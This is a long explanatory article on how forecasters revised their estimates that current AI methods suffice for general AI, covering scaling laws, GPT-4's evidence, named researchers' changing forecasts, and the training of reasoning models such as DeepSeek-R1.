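# How estimates that current AI methods suffice for general AI were revised, from GPT-4 to the 2025 debate over missing capabilities

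## What it means to say that current AI methods suffice

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Forecasts of when it will arrive depend partly on whether the forecaster thinks the techniques behind today's chatbots and coding agents can get there with extension and improvement, or that a different kind of technique must be invented first. A *sufficiency estimate* is the probability a person gives to current AI methods, extended and improved, reaching AGI without a new paradigm. Researchers, company heads and bloggers have published such estimates and revised them, often within a year or two. The estimates are hard to compare because people define "AGI", "current methods" and "suffice" differently.

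### How developers build a language model

The systems in this debate are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter. Training sets these numbers, and nobody writes the rules by hand. Most leading models use a network design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides development into stages, and the debate over whether current methods suffice mostly concerns two of them, pretraining and post-training.

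In *pretraining*, the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast collection of text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The average error is called the *loss*. Weeks or months of training on tens of thousands of chips or more produce a large language model (LLM), which can plausibly continue almost any text and has learned a good deal of knowledge and skill.

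The case for simply making such models bigger rests on *scaling laws*. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that loss falls along a smooth curve as model size, data and computing power ("compute") grow together. For compute the curve is

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

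where $L$ is the loss, $C$ the compute and $C_c$ a constant that the researchers fitted to their results. The exponent is small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, which is about a million. Nor can the curve run down to zero, so other versions add a floor: *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives $L(C) = L_\infty + AC^{-\alpha}$, in which $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes.

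Loss does not directly measure skill, though, and neither equation specifies the loss at which a model could run a laboratory or do a month of accounting. Someone can therefore accept the curve completely and still doubt that it leads to AGI.

The recipe has also changed within pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most extra compute on a larger model, so that ten times the compute meant a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times the data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) drew on over 400 training runs and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Its model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that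 some developers now deliberately use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer takes little compute to run. Few people would call any of these changes a new paradigm, which makes them a fair example of "ordinary improvement".

*Post-training* changes a model's weights after pretraining. In *fine-tuning*, developers continue training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiology images. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts, and training reinforces those that receive a reward. The reward may be based on people's preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether code runs or a sum is right. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks, called *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), is largely responsible for *reasoning models*, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Longer reasoning takes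 more computation per question, and using more computation at this stage to get better answers is called *inference scaling*. Developers also add *scaffolding*, software that gives a model memory, web access and other tools, to turn it into an *agent* that carries out a task in many steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from scaling up pretraining.

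Critics use several terms for what these systems lack. *Continual learning* is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, the way a new employee gets better at a job. Models do have *in-context learning*, which means they can use whatever is in the current input, but their weights don't change, so they don't retain what they learned once the input is gone. *Sample efficiency* is how few examples or attempts a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, compares the 50 supervised hours that a learner driver needs in Florida with the 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving system (not an LLM) has covered. The usual measure for agents is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a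 skilled person. Tidy benchmark problems are poor substitutes for *messy tasks*, which have unclear goals, many possible actions and slow or ambiguous feedback.

### Which AGI, and which methods

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score models on ten abilities, worth 10% each, drawn from psychologists' work on human intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories. A system that scored zero there but was perfect at everything else would reach only 90%, so this definition makes something close to continual learning a condition of AGI.

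Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he told Kantrowitz (2026) that AGI must show every cognitive capability that humans have, including the ability to devise a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. He flatly rejected the wish of OpenAI's Sam Altman that everyone agree we have already passed AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against using humans as the standard, because human cognition is not general either, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. A forecaster who expects LLMs to match competent professionals but never Einstein should give a high sufficiency estimate under the everyday meaning of AGI and a very low one under Hassabis's.

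"Current methods" is just as loose a term, because people disagree about how large a change makes a new *paradigm*, or family of methods that share a basic recipe. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, arranges the history as a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and written-out reasoning in 2024. Anyone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should say how far back it would branch off. In Alexander's account, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, would keep deep learning and drop the LLM, while the critic Gary Marcus would combine insights from deep learning with something else. People also disagree about whether the 2024 step was a new paradigm.

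The claim has two common readings. On the *narrow reading*, larger pretrained language models alone will reach AGI. The *broad reading* adds further training, tools and ordinary improvements. Transformer quotes LeCun as saying "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", which contradicts only the narrow reading, although Hassabis takes LeCun to regard LLMs as a dead end. Hassabis uses "scaling" in the broad sense, telling Kantrowitz that it "also involves innovation". If pushed, though, he would side with those who expect AGI to need one or two major innovations beyond scaling, with large pretrained models as a key component.

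The broad reading is imprecise about where ordinary improvement ends. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* draws the line between two possible successors to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. It argues that engineering and further training would be enough for one with the same architecture that always finds the right web page and runs whatever code the task needs, but that one able to acquire new skills from experience, without an explicit update to its training, would take a scientific advance. This line seems reasonable but not sharp. Developers already fine-tune deployed systems repeatedly and connect them to databases of recent facts. If they did so every night, on each customer's own work, people would disagree about whether this was anything new.

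### Systems that find the missing piece

A third possibility is that current systems fall short of AGI but automate the research that finds what is missing. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that scaling need not solve continual learning directly, because a scaled-up model might work as a researcher and invent the solution. He doubts that this will happen soon, since he expects LLMs to struggle to get outside their own paradigm. The same article reports that others are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two.

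A forum post, *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers: My Current AI-Progress Models*, gives a reason for the doubt. Most research on improving LLMs can be checked by whether the loss fell or the benchmark score rose, so agents can fail repeatedly while the system keeps only the good runs. LLMs might automate the improvement of LLMs in this way and become enormously capable without becoming AGI, because refining existing methods never required a truly new idea. If that is right, the third possibility requires automated AI research to lead beyond the current paradigm.

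An invented forecaster, Nora, shows how much hangs on the choice of reading. Nora divides the future into four cases that do not overlap.

| How AGI comes about | Nora's probability |
|---|---|
| Larger pretrained language models alone reach it | 10% |
| Pretraining alone falls short, but further training, tools and ordinary improvements close the gap | 35% |
| All of that falls short, but the systems automate the research that finds the missing method | 25% |
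| People must find the missing method themselves, or nobody does | 30% |

Nora should put the chance that current methods suffice at 10% on the narrow reading and 45% on the broad one. She should put the chance that today's systems lead to AGI without people having to discover a new paradigm at 70%. Journalists could accurately describe her as a sceptic or a believer, depending on which estimate they quoted. Strictly, the 70% is not an estimate of sufficiency, because it includes cases in which a new paradigm is necessary but people don't have to discover it. It may still be more useful than the 45% for estimating when AGI will arrive.

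### In principle, in practice, and by when

The claim that current AI methods suffice can mean three different things. It can mean that they would produce general AI with some amount of compute and data, that they would do so with the amount developers can actually get, or that they will do so by a given date.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) is a dialogue in which a sceptic and a believer talk past each other on this question. The sceptic estimates that training an AI to write a scientific paper reliably would take $10^{35}$ arithmetic operations and about 100,000 times more data than seems to exist. Chinchilla's ratio gives a figure of that order. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so $10^{35}$ operations at 20 tokens per parameter implies some $6 \times 10^{17}$ tokens, about 400,000 times what Chinchilla was trained on. The believer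 replies that the sceptic has conceded something astonishing, namely that with a bigger internet a fairly simple program would have produced a human-level mind. Both could be right, since the believer is arguing that current methods would work in principle and the sceptic that there is too little data for them to work in practice.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini lists several ways LLMs might level off. Training data, compute or funding could run out, or transformers could have a hard limit, as support vector machines, an older technique, did. Only a hard limit would count against the claim that current methods suffice in principle.

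Patel's own estimate was a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware will reach AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic is right and LLMs and anything like them will fail. These add up to 100%, so they leave no probability for current methods reaching AGI after 2040.

### Why a later date need not mean a lower estimate

A short identity keeps sufficiency and dates apart. Write $p$ for the sufficiency estimate and $T$ for some date. Then

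$$P(\text{AGI by } T) = p \times P(\text{by } T \mid \text{methods suffice}) + (1-p) \times P(\text{by } T \mid \text{they do not})$$

The bar means "given that". Suppose a forecaster puts $p$ at 60% and thinks AGI by 2035 is 80% likely if current methods suffice and 25% likely if they do not. The total is 0.48 + 0.10, or 58%. If chip supplies tighten and the forecaster cuts the 80% to 50%, the total drops to 40%, but $p$ is still 60%. Another forecaster with the same starting numbers might come to doubt the methods, cut $p$ to about 27%, and also reach 40%. Someone who sees only the forecast for 2035 cannot tell these two revisions apart.

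The date can even move closer while $p$ falls. If automated research discovers a new paradigm, that case belongs in the second term because current methods did not suffice. A forecaster who starts to take this possibility seriously might lower $p$ from 60% to 50% but raise the 25% to 50%, which increases the chance of AGI by 2035 from 58% to 65%.

Alexander's post roughly estimates that second term with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has gone on for a given time will probably go on for about as long again. The transformer came nine years before 2026, so the median estimate is another nine years for the next advance of that size, and sixteen for one as large as deep learning. One formula that fits is $a/(a+t)$ for the chance of waiting more than $t$ further years when $a$ have already passed. It gives a 25% chance of an advance within $a/3$ years, which matches the post's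 figures of three years and about five. A single past interval is weak evidence for any rule, and a discovery would lead to AGI only if it were the right one and somebody built it at scale. The post plausibly argues that scaling up would be faster this time, since it took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, and the big laboratories already have the computers.

### How much a piece of evidence should move the estimate

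Evidence should raise $p$ only if it is more likely when current methods suffice than when they do not. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the methods suffice, divided by its probability if they do not. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A result that is three times as likely if the methods suffice should raise an estimate of 50% (odds of 1 to 1) to 75% (3 to 1), and an estimate of 20% (1 to 4) to about 43% (3 to 4).

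A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change anyone's estimate, however impressive it is. According to the forum post with the four scenarios, LLMs could automate formal mathematics in every scenario, including the ones in which they never become AGI. The ratio for that result would be close to 1, so it would carry little weight by itself.

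## How GPT-4 changed beliefs about scaling language models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. By August, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Yann LeCun, had both cut decades off their forecasts of human-level AI. Researchers surveyed later that year also gave earlier dates than those surveyed in 2022. Neither Hinton nor Bengio published an estimate of how likely existing methods were to suffice for general AI. Bengio's confidence in those methods seems to have changed much less than his dates.

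### Forecasts before GPT-4

In 2022, a forum commenter guessed that deep learning was about one transformer-sized advance short of human-level AI. The commenter reasoned that a model that improved on recent ones as much as those had improved on pre-transformer models would probably be at least human-level. The commenter expected this advance to come well before scaling alone could reach AGI, and put the chance of reaching AGI within about five years without it at perhaps 5 to 10%. If another year or two passed without such an advance, the whole forecast would move later. GPT-4 was still a transformer, so someone who applied this rule strictly could have concluded from its release that AGI was further away.

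Others had already changed their views the opposite way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that he updated "hard" during the pandemic, once he saw the empirical case that a generative AI revolution was imminent. In *Updating my AI timelines*, a forecaster who had built a forecasting model with a median date of 2037 for transformative AI also reported updating, after using ChatGPT and other language models. The forecaster attributed the change to earlier ignorance, not to any major new ability in GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. GPT-4 should have changed the views of people like these less, because they already expected something like it.

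### What GPT-4 added as evidence

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any results from that run. It based the prediction on smaller models trained by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a scaling law with a floor, $L(C) = aC^b + c$, to their losses. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

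Loss is not skill, so OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The fitted relation was

$$-E_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

The left side is the average, over a set of problems $P$, of the negative logarithm of a model's chance of solving each one. It is zero for a perfect model and larger for a worse one. The constants $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive. If $k$ were 0.1 (an invented value) and a small model typically succeeded on 10% of its attempts, the left side would be 2.3. Using a thousand times the compute would multiply this by $1000^{-0.1}$, or about a half, giving 1.15, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 32%.

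These forecasts were based on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and they were accurate for most of the six difficulty groups. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method only works on problems that every model, including the small ones, solves at least once in many tries. It can therefore forecast how reliably a large model will do something that small models already do occasionally, but not when a skill will first appear, which is the main question for people asking about AGI.

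OpenAI conceded that some abilities remain hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on the task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. This result supports scaling, but it also shows that extrapolating from small models can be misleading.

Someone outside OpenAI made a forecast similar to the company's. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* reviews earlier predictions of the model's loss and some of its capabilities, which were based on scaling laws and assumed no significant algorithmic advance. It concludes that they were fairly accurate. These forecasts should not have changed the mind of a sceptic who already accepted the scaling laws and doubted only that they led to AGI, but the exam results were harder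 to dismiss.

| Test, as OpenAI ran it | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam for US lawyers (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| US biology olympiad semifinal (out of 150) | 43 | 87 |
| AP Calculus BC (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| LeetCode programming problems, hard (out of 45) | 0 | 3 |
| AP English Literature (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
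| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

The improvement was broad but had gaps. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams. Some exam questions had appeared in the training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. On multiple-choice questions, the model did about as well before training on human feedback as after, which suggests that pretraining produced most of the gain. This favours the narrow reading that larger pretrained models are enough for general AI.

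The most famous of these results, GPT-4's bar exam score, was inflated. OpenAI placed it around the 90th percentile, but *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* finds support for that figure only in February sittings of the Illinois exam, when most candidates are retaking it after failing in July. The paper estimates that GPT-4 would place at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates overall and the 42nd on the essays. The same method puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile. The correction matters a lot for deciding whether to trust GPT-4 with legal work, but the improvement over GPT-3.5 is still very large.

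OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training compute, data or training method, which makes the model harder to use as evidence about scaling. Outsiders could see that a larger effort along familiar lines had produced a much better model, but they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from size and how much from better data or algorithms. This makes little difference on the broad reading, which counts all of these as ordinary improvement.

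GPT-4 also passed some tests that critics had expected language models to fail. Patel gives two examples from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker had listed limitations that he said neural networks must have in representing the rules of language, and at first glance GPT-4 seemed to have none of them. He had also pointed to lapses of common sense in ChatGPT that GPT-4 fixed about a month later. Passing a critic's test is better evidence than passing a developer's, because the critic chose the test expecting models to fail it. But it mainly discredits that critic's account of what is missing, and other accounts may still be correct.

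Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had early access to GPT-4, tested it on tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and psychology. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), they argued that it could reasonably be viewed as an early, still incomplete version of AGI, but that going further might require a new paradigm beyond next-word prediction. They were concerned in part about planning, because a model that writes an answer one word at a time has no separate stage for working out where the answer is going. Reasoning models, which arrived eighteen months later, still predict the next token but can plan in writing before they answer. It is debatable whether this is the new paradigm that Bubeck and colleagues had in mind.

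### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter

Hinton left Google in May 2023, partly because of his age. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he also left because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He told The New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* cites GPT-4 as a main reason for this change and quotes his method, which was to project the progress of the past five years forward.

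Hinton also suggested that GPT-4 may have a much better learning algorithm than people do. He told an interviewer that it knows hundreds of times more than any one person, although the technology behind ChatGPT has at most about a trillion connections, far fewer than a brain. According to Fortune (2023), he thought the old criticism that neural networks learn much more slowly than people no longer held, because systems like GPT-4 learn new things very quickly. If he is right, no learning method is missing, and current methods are likely to suffice for general AI.

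The argument has a weak point, which is that a network can use its connections efficiently, storing a great deal of knowledge in few of them, and still use data inefficiently. GPT-4 was trained on vastly more text than any person could read. The quick learning that Hinton described seems to be mostly in-context learning, which is lost when the input is removed. In 2025, critics named sample efficiency and lasting learning as the two main things that language models lack.

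In a 2023 interview published by WNYC Studios, Bengio told David Remnick that most AI researchers had expected it to take perhaps 10 or 20 years to reach GPT-4's level of competence and perhaps 50 to reach human-level intelligence. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that his own estimate for human-level intelligence had gone from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

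Bengio must have shortened his estimate of the time from GPT-4 to human-level AI, because GPT-4's early arrival alone can't explain so large a change in his forecast. Under the old expectations, human-level AI would come 30 to 40 years after something like GPT-4. If GPT-4 had arrived early and later progress still took as long as expected, the new forecast would have been 30 to 40 years.

He gave two reasons. The first was that GPT-4 showed clear progress at deliberate reasoning, although probably nothing fundamental had changed apart from more compute and longer training or better data. This is evidence that current methods suffice. The second was that he had been working for over two years on a new way of training large networks, which might close the remaining gap. This is a reason to expect a new method soon, so it should not raise the estimated chance that current methods suffice. It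 belongs in the second term of the identity given earlier, the chance of AGI by some date if current methods fall short.

Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he, Hinton and LeCun all now considered it plausible that human-level AI was a few years to a couple of decades away (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). Hinton believed that researchers probably already knew the necessary ingredients. Bengio and LeCun believed that researchers had mostly worked out intuitive intelligence but were still missing aspects of reasoning, though Bengio thought a breakthrough could be close. If Bengio described their views accurately, Hinton should have thought it much more likely than the other two did that current methods would suffice, even though their timelines were nearly the same.

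TIME reported that Hinton and Bengio separately expected AI that outperforms humans at all tasks within 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043 if counted from 2023. In April 2025 Hinton gave 4 to 19 years for superintelligent AI, or between 2029 and 2044. Both ends of his range had moved a year later, although PPC Land described the new forecast as a significant acceleration. Hinton did say, however, that AI had developed faster than he expected and that there was a good chance of superintelligent AI in ten years or less.

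The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had been much more dismissive. In a June 2022 article for The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, he described asking GPT-3 nonsense questions with his colleague David Bender. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter called its answers "cluelessly clueless" and said that a machine that knew itself as people do was at least decades away.

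A year later, in a podcast interview released in June 2023, Hofstadter said that AI might soon eclipse humanity, though he was torn over whether "soon" meant five years or twenty. He was surprised that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction, which suggests that he would once have ruled out this kind of architecture. This forecast is not quite comparable with his earlier one, which concerned self-knowledge rather than intelligence. GPT-4 was also not the only cause of his change of mind, since he described a series of shocks going back to the chess computer Deep Blue. He still did not trust these systems, and The Decoder (2023) quotes him calling it a deep mistake to treat programs with no experience outside text as reliable authorities on the world.

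### Those who still wanted a breakthrough

Gary Marcus argued in a March 2022 article that scaling would not be enough for general intelligence, and GPT-4 did not change his mind. In 2024 he reviewed the article's claims in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He acknowledged immense progress, including GPT-4, but marked most of his claims "still true" and said he still thought AI needed a paradigm shift.

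GPT-4 could hardly have changed this scorecard, because several of the claims are that deep learning systems make stupid errors, produce misinformation or lack genuine understanding, and these could all stay true even if models improved greatly. Marcus also took credit for retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, because he regards it as borrowing from the symbolic techniques he had recommended. Many people would call it an ordinary improvement to a language model. He concluded that LLMs "on their own" are not the answer to AGI, and someone with a high estimate on the broad reading could agree.

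Sam Altman, whose company had built GPT-4, said in November 2023 that language models could still improve a great deal but that AGI would need another breakthrough. His standard for AGI seems to have been demanding, since he gave discovering new physics as an example of what such models might never do. Marcus listed Altman, LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Bill Gates among those who had recognised that a plateau might be coming. Even if making language models larger did lead to a plateau, further training and tools might still have got past it.

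### The case for and against scaling in December 2023

Patel published his dialogue between a believer and a sceptic nine months after GPT-4. The sceptic doubts that models can solve the data shortage described earlier by generating their own training material. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could improve by playing itself because every game had a winner, but there is no such rule for deciding whether new reasoning has succeeded. Searching through possible thoughts would also take far more compute than searching through Go moves, on top of the billionfold increase that the sceptic already thinks necessary.

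The believer answers that models only have to be better at judging reasoning than at producing it, and that reinforcement learning becomes practical once a model is right some of the time. The arithmetic supports the second point. In 1,000 attempts at a proof, a model that succeeds once in 100 tries will produce about ten successes that training can reward, while a model that succeeds once in a million tries will almost certainly produce none. So a method that failed on weaker models might work on GPT-4 unchanged. The believer adds that other laboratories had only just built models as good as GPT-4, so the lack of public results meant little.

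The sceptic replied that nobody had shown reinforcement learning increasing a model's underlying abilities, rather than bringing out abilities that pretraining had already produced. If that stayed true, self-generated data could not make up the shortage. A new architecture probably wouldn't either, because it would need a larger jump in sample efficiency than the transformer made over its predecessor, the LSTM, which dates from the 1990s.

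They also disagree about what benchmarks measure. The believer points to steady gains over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The sceptic says that MMLU mostly tests recall, citing a question about who was president when Bill Clinton was born. On SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix real problems in software projects, GPT-4 solved 1.7% and Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 4.8%. Google's Gemini Ultra used an estimated five times GPT-4's compute but got about the same scores on standard tests. The believer blames Google's weaker algorithms. This is a reasonable guess, but it implies that scores depend on more than compute.

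The believer overstates how much extra spending would settle the dispute. By the believer's figures, developers could train a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute before spending 1% of world GDP. That is four of the nine orders of magnitude that the sceptic says are needed. Better chips and algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 100,000, and the two characters are mostly guessing about whether they can.

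### What Patel's 70% and 30% mean

Patel gave a 70% chance to current methods reaching AGI by 2040 and 30% to the sceptic being right. The 70% is the product of $p$, the probability that current methods suffice for AGI, and $q$, the probability that AGI arrives by 2040 if they do. Since $p = 0.70/q$, the 70% alone doesn't determine $p$.

| Chance of AGI by 2040 if current methods suffice ($q$) | Implied sufficiency estimate ($p$) | Left for the sceptic |
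|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 78% | 22% |
| 80% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 100% | 0% |

Patel's 30% fits only the top row. He called the figures tentative and probably didn't mean to rule out success after 2040. His probability that current methods suffice for general AI is therefore best read as 70% or somewhat more, since part of the 30% would cover that later success.

The 70% also leaves out the chance that a new paradigm produces AGI by 2040, so it is not his total probability of AGI by that date. In 2025, the podcast Limitless summarised his view as a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, by any route. If that summary is accurate, his probability of AGI by 2040 through current methods had fallen by at least ten points, to 60% or less.

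### An estimate built from ten factors

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a different method, multiplying ten probabilities, and got a much lower estimate of 0.4%. Sanders worked at OpenAI, so the scepticism came partly from inside the industry. The contest question they answered was about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they took to mean under $25 an hour, with robots for the physical work.

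Each probability is conditional on the earlier factors having come true. They gave 60% to the invention of the necessary algorithms and 40% to a way for AI to learn jobs faster than people do, for a combined 24%. The other eight factors are low enough running costs (16%), robots (60%), enough chips and power (46%), and avoiding delays from regulation (70%), AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and depressions (95%). These eight multiply to about 1.7%, which brings the overall estimate to 0.4%. Most of the gap between 0.4% and Patel's 70% therefore comes from requirements that have little to do with whether language models can become generally intelligent.

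Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that "something fundamental is missing on the algorithm side", and their 60% was the chance that somebody would find it in time, not the chance that current methods suffice. They pointed to slow progress on tasks that should be much easier than AGI. Programmers could not get a simulated worm with 302 neurons to crawl or eat, and companies had been wrong about self-driving cars for decades. They also recalled Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. Seven years later there was a shortage of radiologists. This is a good reason to discount Hinton's dates, but it is weaker evidence about whether current methods suffice, since a hospital may keep its radiologists for reasons other than the quality of the software.

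The 40% estimate rests on how long it takes to learn by practice. An AI chef that learns from each soufflé before baking the next can't bake a hundred any faster than a person can. If AI had to learn professions this way, training would take decades even after somebody invented the right algorithm. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw possible ways to speed this up, including simulated tasks and many copies practising at once while updating a shared model. Developers of reasoning models later did much the same for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check thousands of attempts in parallel, but baking a soufflé is still slow.

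They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, since ten factors of 80% come to 11%. But they said that all ten events were necessary and that they had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones. Even so, success at one step can make later steps much easier. An AI with the right algorithms might itself work out how to learn faster or run more cheaply, so 40% for faster learning and 16% for lower running costs seem low once such an AI exists. They considered this effect for hardware and expected physical limits to leave AI little room to speed up progress.

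### Which of the sceptic's premises faced a test

The claim that reinforcement learning had not added ability was important and the easiest to test. Developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train reasoning models in late 2024, and in 2025 researchers examined whether this training creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The related objection, that reasoning has no clear signal of success like winning a game of Go, was only partly true. Developers started with mathematics and code, where answers can be checked automatically, but most messy tasks have no such check.

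GPT-4 solved 1.7% of the problems in SWE-bench, but by 2025 the best models were solving most of those in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked for fairness. GPT-4's score was therefore a poor guide to what language models could do with further training and tools.

The prediction that high-quality text would run out in 2024 is harder to judge. Developers did come to rely more on post-training and on compute at the time of use, but they could have done so because data had become scarce or simply because those methods had become the cheaper way to improve a model.

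## How reasoning models are trained, and the forecasts they shortened

In late 2024, some of the people who had done most to scale up pretraining began to say publicly that its returns were shrinking. Meanwhile, developers were releasing the first reasoning models. By January 2025, the heads of three leading laboratories were forecasting AGI sooner, or more confidently, than before. Of the three, only Sam Altman made a claim about whether existing methods were enough, and he gave no probability.

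### The doubts of late 2024

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that November that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) also cited three unnamed sources who described delays and disappointing results at major laboratories trying to beat GPT-4. The article lists hardware failures, power shortages and a lack of fresh data among the difficulties. Only the lack of data is a problem with the method. A training run that fails because chips break doesn't show what the finished model could have done.

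Sutskever returned to the data shortage in a talk at the NeurIPS conference on 13 December. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, as Dastin reported in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024). He argued this because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet. By the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 1,000 times the compute should use about 32 times the text. Without that text, the developer can still train a larger model, but will get less improvement for the money.

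The sceptic in Patel's dialogue had made a similar argument against the narrow reading in practice. Sutskever suggested that models could generate new data themselves or weigh several answers before replying. He didn't conclude that AGI was far away, and he said superintelligent machines would "obviously" come.

The word "plateau" may also overstate what had happened, because a modest improvement at great expense is roughly what the scaling laws predict.

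### How reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards works

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 but published little about their training. The best-documented early case comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had been through pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens and nothing else. They first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no human-written examples of reasoning. Training repeated four steps:

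1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, with an instruction to write out its reasoning before the answer. It makes 16 separate attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the code against a set of tests. Correct attempts earn a reward, and so do attempts that follow the required layout. Nothing grades the reasoning itself.
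3. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step gives each attempt a score called its *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, ignoring the reward for layout. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt then scores $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73$ and each wrong one scores $-0.58$.

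| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

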